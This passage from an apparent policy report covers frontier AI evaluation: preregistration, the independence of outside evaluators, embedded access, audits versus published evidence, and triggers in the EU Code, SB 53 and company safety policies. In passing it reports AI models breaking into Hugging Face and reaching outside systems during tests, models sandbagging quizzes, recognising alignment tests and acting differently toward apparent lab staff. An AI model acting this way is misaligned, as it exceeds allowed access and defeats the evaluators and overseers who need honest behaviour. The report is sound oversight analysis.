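For a triage assistant, the plan might specify the exact version, 1,000 cases from a particular hospital, three runs per case, and a main result, which would be the share of high-risk patients the assistant under-triages. It would also set the highest acceptable share and commit the developer to publishing the result either way. The developer could still run and publish other tests if it labelled them as unplanned. Unplanned tests matter because some of the most useful tests begin as a hunch, like the testers' feeling that something was off about GPT-4o.

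Carro and colleagues have proposed a preregistration protocol for AI, called Prep-eval, but the practice has hardly begun. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

A developer won't want to publish its evaluation plan months before a model's release, because that would reveal the model. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan (a short code that would change if anyone altered a word) and reveal the plan later. But a developer could file ten plans this way and reveal only the one that worked out, so someone outside the company has to keep count of them.

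A developer could also run the test first and file the plan afterwards. An outside evaluator can prevent this by withholding the questions until the developer has filed the plan. Preregistration is much more convincing when someone other than the developer controls part of the process.

### Who the outside evaluators are

Developers do most of the testing in system cards themselves, despite the long lists of outside partners. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and developers sometimes fund organisations that help evaluate their models.

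This finding differs from that of *Evaluation Cards*, in which just 0.8% of safety results came only from developers, because the two studies counted different things. Outsiders can run a public safety benchmark on any model that is on sale, but many tests in system cards use private questions, unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

An outside evaluator can add a second measurement, expertise the developer lacks, and questions the developer has never seen. It also has less to gain from a good result, at least in principle. Readers can judge how much of this applies only if the evaluator describes its own position. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed six things that every evaluation report should cover. They then scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for nothing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one:

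| What to report | Examples | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are | Expertise, track record, possible biases | 0.75 |
| What they tested | Model or whole product, purpose, when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | Procedure, and why it suits the purpose | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Safeguards on or off, view of the model's internals, time, money, computing power | 0.35 |
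| Integrity | Who chose the evaluators, who paid them and on what terms | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks, and how to request a correction | 1.10 |

Only seven reports covered access, and none covered it fully. Without details about access, readers can't tell how much to trust a finding of no danger.

Reports did worse on integrity. Only three got a point for it, all from developers, mostly for describing the terms for people who provided human baselines. None of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes got a point for integrity. No report in the set stated when its results would stop applying, for example after substantial further training.

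The scores measure only what the reports disclose, so an excellent evaluation could score 0 for integrity. Staufer and colleagues also used a coarse scale and a small sample, and practice may have improved since. But the rules at the time gave evaluators little reason to disclose more. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for reporting on integrity and two for reporting on access.

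More than 100 researchers and others have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. It also says that evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and the nature of their access.

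The Forum also has a longer standard on independence, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. He says its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company, used to consult for it or have a job offer pending, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His most serious objection is that an evaluator who hopes to evaluate the company's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one.

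Better disclosure can address most of his list, but not the last point, because the evaluator's interest in future access remains after it is disclosed. To remove that interest, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator. The audits that Illinois will require and those in the White House accord have the same weakness, because under both the company hires its own auditor.

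### What companies did with the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that could count as safety hazards under the developers' own published frameworks.

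The researchers judged that 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The study can't show what share of dangers companies ignored, because it counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. The 86% therefore includes findings that a company addressed quietly or with a fix it had already been planning. Companies may well have acted more often than the public can confirm.

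That is still a serious criticism, because a hospital that reads about a weakness in the model behind its triage assistant can't tell whether the company fixed it without saying so or left it unfixed. Evaluators could find out in many cases by rerunning the failed test, with variations, on the next version. Companies could provide the answer with less effort by publishing a list of outside findings with a sentence on what they did about each.

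### Why access alone is not enough

In the autumn of 2026, the debate turned to evaluators who work inside the companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outsiders access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, with the right to publish what they find. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all staff use of a model, which nobody can learn about by prompting the model. Apollo has an interest here because it does this kind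 of work, but the argument is sound. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* adds that people outside the labs had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened in the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

An evaluator can have extensive access to a company and still learn little, a problem summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Access yields evidence only when the evaluator observes something that would probably have come out differently if the company's claim were false. Suppose a company lets an evaluator search all its records of model behavior, and the evaluator finds no break-ins. That is good evidence that none occurred if the search would have caught 95% of them, but almost no evidence if the evaluator read only the files the company suggested, even though the access was the same.

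Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can explain which documents matter. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which few outside organisations could afford.

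However, auditors who share an office and socialise with the people they are checking will find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having a second team that never enters the building read the first team's evidence.

Close access can even change how a model behaves. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs, although the effects were small on average. An evaluator using an employee's account may therefore see slightly better behavior than the public will, and should repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

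The agreements so far are narrower than the pledges. OpenAI signed contracts with four outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but objects that the assessors don't get the employee-level access Altman had promised. Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating how much the company removed and whether the missing parts affect the conclusion.

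### Publish the evidence, or audit the claim?

People who want more outside evaluation disagree about what it should produce. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to publish the evidence itself. Others want evaluators to check specific claims and report whether they are true.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI, because those claims are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's claims cover all the important questions. If a company announced that its model is "very unlikely to undermine human oversight", two competent auditors could read the same files and disagree, and nobody could show which was wrong. A good score on alignment benchmarks wouldn't settle the question, because training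 may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

She therefore wants outsiders to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, finding creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, which is hard to do privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the argument about safety standards, and readers could judge the evaluators.

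The last benefit seems the most important. If evaluators publish only a verdict, readers can't tell a lenient evaluator from a rigorous one, and companies have good reason to hire the lenient one. Publishing the evidence lets readers spot a weak investigation. It would also partly address Bak-Coleman's worry about future access, because an evaluator who went easy on a company would risk embarrassment when others read the evidence.

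Auditing defined claims has support from industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outside assessments can confirm developers' safety claims, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats them as additional evidence for such claims. Companies may like this approach partly because they get to choose the claims. A better argument for it, which also applies to safety cases, is that critics can show that a precise claim is wrong but cannot refute a large body of evidence with no claim attached.

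For this kind of check, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Most buyers need somebody else to answer these questions. A hospital, for example, has nobody to read hundreds of transcripts, and would be better served by a verdict from an auditor it could hold responsible.

An auditor can also use evidence that should stay private, such as a model's answers to questions about dangerous viruses. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators need confidentiality as much as developers do, for instance to keep developers from training on their questions. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* cites FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic products, as a precedent. Since 1995, NIST has run a program that validates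 products against the standard, and federal purchasing rules created a market for those that pass.

The precedent also shows that auditing works for claims with an agreed test. Cryptographers agree that a correct product must produce a certain output for a given input and key. As Cotra points out, nobody can write a similar test for whether a model will stay under human control. But many claims in a system card are much closer to the cryptographic kind. An auditor could check today whether a developer tested the version it released, whether it published every test it planned, and whether a triage assistant under-triages fewer than 5% of a hospital's high-risk patients. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices, and questions like the first two would be a good place to start.

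An audit is the better choice for such claims because it takes readers less effort, and the evidence would add little to the verdict. On loss of control, Cotra has the stronger argument for now, because a verdict on a vague claim mostly reflects the auditor's opinion.

Evaluators could test whether a claim is precise enough to audit by giving two teams the same claim and the same access, and having them work separately. The claim is precise enough if their verdicts usually match. If they often differ, readers need the evidence to decide between them. Evaluators could also count how often outside readers find serious mistakes in investigations that publish their evidence. If readers almost never find any, publishing the evidence does less good than Cotra hopes.

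Her approach also depends on how much evidence remains after redaction. She acknowledges that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in left out its investigators' prompts and code, but she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. An evaluator could test this by giving the published version to experts who had seen nothing else. If they reached a different conclusion from the people who had seen everything, the public version would be missing something important, and readers would still have to rely on an auditor.

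## Which results should trigger action

The Belfer Center's study found that companies seldom respond publicly and specifically to outside findings about their models. Companies would find it harder to ignore these findings if they committed in advance to triggers, which link a result or event to a required step.

Some steps cost far more than others, so they call for different amounts of evidence:

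| Step | Example of a trigger | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper testing | A model passes a cheap quiz on virology | Weak, because a false alarm costs only some testing |
| An updated report | The developer gives a released model new tools | A material change is enough |
| Notice to a regulator | The developer suspects that its model contributed to a death | Reasonable suspicion |
| Stronger safeguards | Tests can't rule out that a model could help make a weapon | Serious doubt about safety |
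| A pause | The developer can't show that the risk is acceptable | Modest for a few days, much stronger for many months |

### How often an alarm is true

Suppose 5% of new models have a dangerous ability, and a cheap test gives the right answer 90% of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike. These would be the results for 1,000 models:

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
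| Alarm | 45 | 95 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are true. Harmless models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a low error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. If only 1% of models were dangerous, about 8% of alarms would be true.

An alarm from the cheap test raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 32%. The developer should then run a better, more expensive test rather than abandon the model, which would be a mistake about two times out of three. If the second test is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models and 10 of the 95 harmless ones. About 81% of those alarms will be true, and the developer will have run the expensive test 140 times instead of 1,000.

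The two tests together miss about 10 of the 50 dangerous models. The developer can reduce this number by making the cheap test flag more models. If the cheap test caught 99% of dangerous models but also flagged 30% of harmless ones, about 335 models would need the expensive test, and the two tests together would miss only five or six dangerous ones.

However, the errors may not be independent. A model that deliberately underperforms on a quiz may do the same in a simulated laboratory, and testers who prompt it badly on one test may do so on another.

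The developer also has to decide what to do while the better test is running. A precaution that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking if the chance of danger times the harm exceeds the loss the precaution causes. At a 32% chance of danger, the harm has to be only about three times that loss. A two-week delay easily meets this standard if the possible harm is an epidemic.

### Triggers in the EU Code

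The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has triggers for all five steps. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to choose and justify "trigger points" for lighter tests, such as quick automated ones, throughout a model's life. A trigger point can be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training computation, a wider group of users or access to a new tool. Under Measure 1.2, these test results help determine whether the developer broadens its assessment or carries out a full assessment.

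This is a sensible use of low-effort tests as early warnings, but the Code doesn't specify how far apart the trigger points can be or which scores should cause concern. A developer could therefore test rarely and set a high threshold for concern.

To decide when to add safeguards or pause, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It must leave a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation or safeguards that attackers get around. With a ten-point margin below a threshold of 65%, for example, the developer would have to act at 55%, so the earlier model's score of 60% on laboratory troubleshooting would require action.

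A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. The Code gives these examples:

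- a condition under which the developer had said its case would fail has come true;
- the model's abilities or behavior have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- new developments cast serious doubt on the tests or the risk assessment.

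Some of these results could require action in cases a developer might not expect. A competitor with a model similar to OpenAI's might also have to update its report because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Evidence that models recognize alignment tests could also require an update, even if the developer hasn't changed its model.

If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must complete the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The exception for unchanged models is risky because users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. However, a big enough improvement in testing methods would separately require an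 update.

Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for telling the AI Office about serious incidents:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

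A developer must report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model was responsible. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the developer has one less reason to wait until it is certain.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Anthropic found the record of a January 2026 break-in only in August, so a five-day reporting period would have started seven months after the event. A deadline therefore does little good unless the developer searches its records. The Code separately requires signatories to keep track of incidents.

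The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and how the developer is responding. An analysis of the causes can come later. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting in stages makes sense because early explanations can change, as Anthropic's explanation of its models' break-ins did between July and September.

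### What California leaves to developers

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it decides that a model has been "substantially modified". A substantial modification triggers a new transparency report. The law's reporting section doesn't set the thresholds or define "substantially modified", so a developer could count further training as a substantial modification but not the addition of new tools, even if the tools let the model do much more damage.

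OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers SB 53 and the EU's rules, applies to models OpenAI has released. In some cases, it also applies to models used only inside the company, for risks that arise from getting around oversight. A dangerous ability might therefore appear in an internal model some time before it triggers the full process.

A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently raise a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and explain the change weeks later. The change might be justified, but outsiders would have no chance to object before the release.

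A separate section of SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to notify an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, the choices California faces in carrying out the law include how much detail frameworks need and how to sort information about incidents.

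### Combining ability and behavior

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" for deciding which models the EU should classify as posing systemic risk. Classification now depends mainly on how capable a model is. Vanschoren would add safety benchmarks, which test for harmful answers and behavior. He argues that a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and that a less capable one may still readily help with a cyberattack. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study as an outside expert's opinion, not as its own position.

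To limit costs, every general-purpose model would start with cheap tests of its abilities and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below an ability threshold and showed no warning signs would usually need no further testing. All other models, and any meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to targeted tests of risks such as biological weapons. A group of experts would set the threshold, and Vanschoren suggests updating the benchmarks about every six months.

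He doesn't specify exactly how the two kinds of result should combine. The choice matters a great deal, as the earlier example shows if two independent tests are each right 90% of the time and 5% of models are dangerous:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either test is positive | 99% | 19% | 22% |
| Alarm only if both are positive | 81% | 1% | 81% |

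The "either" rule is better for choosing which models to examine more closely, because it misses so few. Requiring both would also exempt a highly capable model that refused every harmful request in the test, even though someone might jailbreak it the day after its release. The percentages are only illustrative, since real tests of ability and behavior don't measure the same thing.

Safety benchmarks are also still immature. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. Classifying models based on a 10% failure rate would therefore capture many of them, so such a score is better used to trigger further tests.

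### Who has to prove what

Dangerous-capability tests are often inconclusive, and the release decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. Weak testing makes release easier if a developer needs stronger safeguards only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous, and harder if the developer must show that it is safe.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a set of safeguards called ASL-3 because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help with biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers and stronger protection against theft of the model. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to make "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from the policy's thresholds, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic could have loosened the safeguards later if better tests had been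 reassuring, but it couldn't have undone an attack.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded sophisticated insiders more generally. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from many people getting unguarded access, most likely through a jailbreak. The argument is plausible, but because Anthropic made the change just before it needed the safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether it would have reached the same view without a release approaching.

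Anthropic's current policy promises less. It recommends that all developers with dangerous models make a "strong argument" that those models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation if others don't. It argues that if careful companies pause and others don't, the least careful will set the pace of development.

Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions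 hold, so the promise may rarely lead to a delay. It can still choose to pause in other cases.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both points seem right, because a promise to pause doesn't protect anyone if nobody believes it, and a weaker promise from a company known for caution makes it easier for others to promise even less.

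The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", the framework requires such safeguards during development too. An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that under the same update, OpenAI might release even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Competitors' behavior can therefore weaken OpenAI's commitments as well as Anthropic's.

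In August 2026, OpenAI began preparing another version of the framework. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). The pause followed an incident rather than a benchmark score, so a company that sets triggers only for scores would be unprepared for such a case.

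The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to be triggered before a model reaches a "critical capability level". Once a model reaches such a level, the company must approve a safety case before general release. The early alert is useful because it gives staff time to prepare safeguards. But all three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and how much evidence of safety they must provide depends largely on that decision.

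### Disputes over whether a trigger applied

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, OpenAI might have violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

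OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said that indirect tests and its experts' judgment had not shown such autonomy in this model, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI may well have read the framework as its writers intended, but it was interpreting an ambiguous rule when one reading would have required more work before release. It also used different burdens of proof for hacking and autonomy. Being unable to rule out hacking ability was enough to require safeguards, but for autonomy, OpenAI relied on the lack of evidence that the model had the ability. A framework should state which burden of proof applies to each condition.

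Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has caused a similar dispute. A company can cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, a company that normally achieves a 9-fold yearly gain in "effective" scale, which combines computing power and efficiency, would need to make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version. In the policy's example, that would produce about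 a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to rely on such a small difference.

Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the policy and METR's later findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November, though she had not seen METR's unredacted report.

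On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast is wise here, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research is done. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

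Meeting the threshold didn't automatically lead to a pause. The policy calls for detailed logs of AI development, ambitious security projects, alignment assessments and reports with outside review. Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications. An important trigger should come with a public notice and a deadline for each step.

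### Four criteria for a trigger

These cases suggest that a good trigger is set in advance, tied to a harm, sensitive enough and hard to game.

A developer should set the threshold for action before it sees the result, because otherwise it can move the threshold just above the score. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026 and revised the one for AI research in July. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if the model's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold.

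Anthropic published both changes, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on each. A developer sometimes has good reason to change a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic decided that its original threshold for a model's ability to replicate itself didn't call for stricter safeguards, and that reaching it would trigger more testing instead. Forbidding such changes would keep mistaken thresholds in place. A better rule would require the developer to apply both the old and new thresholds to its next model and publish both results. If the results differed, the old threshold would apply until an outside reviewer approved the change.

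Developers should also tie the trigger to a harm. Training computation is easy to check, but it is a poor indicator of whether a model would help a terrorist. Anthropic's reworded biology threshold is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. This is more directly related to the harm, but two careful teams could disagree about whether a model meets it. A developer can use both kinds of threshold by investigating the vaguer question whenever a test produces a precise result. For example, Anthropic could commit to an outside review if graders ever score a model-assisted biology report above 5 out of 10 for feasibility.

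A trigger is sensitive if it goes off in most of the cases that matter. The fivefold uplift threshold for Claude Opus 4 had no sensitivity, because no model could have reached it. Before adopting a trigger, a developer should work out what result a dangerous model would produce and check that this result would set off the trigger.

Gaming of tests is hardest to prevent when a low score lets the developer avoid work. The developer should respond to a missing or doubtful test as it would to a worrying result, so that it gains nothing by testing badly. A simpler trigger can also help. When Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its earlier threshold for automating AI research, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Outsiders can check that condition much more easily than whether a model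 would dramatically speed up research, though they may still disagree about what counts as "clearly" more capable.

A hospital could apply the same criteria to its triage assistant. Suppose it reviews 100 high-risk patients each month and has agreed with the vendor that if the assistant under-triages six or more, nurses will check every high-risk case until the hospital has reviewed a larger sample. If the true under-triage rate is an acceptable 3%, chance alone will trigger these checks in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. If an update raises the rate to 10%, there is a 94% chance of triggering them in the first full month. Catching such a failure early is worth one unnecessary round of checks a year, but six errors in 100 wouldn't justify cancelling the contract.
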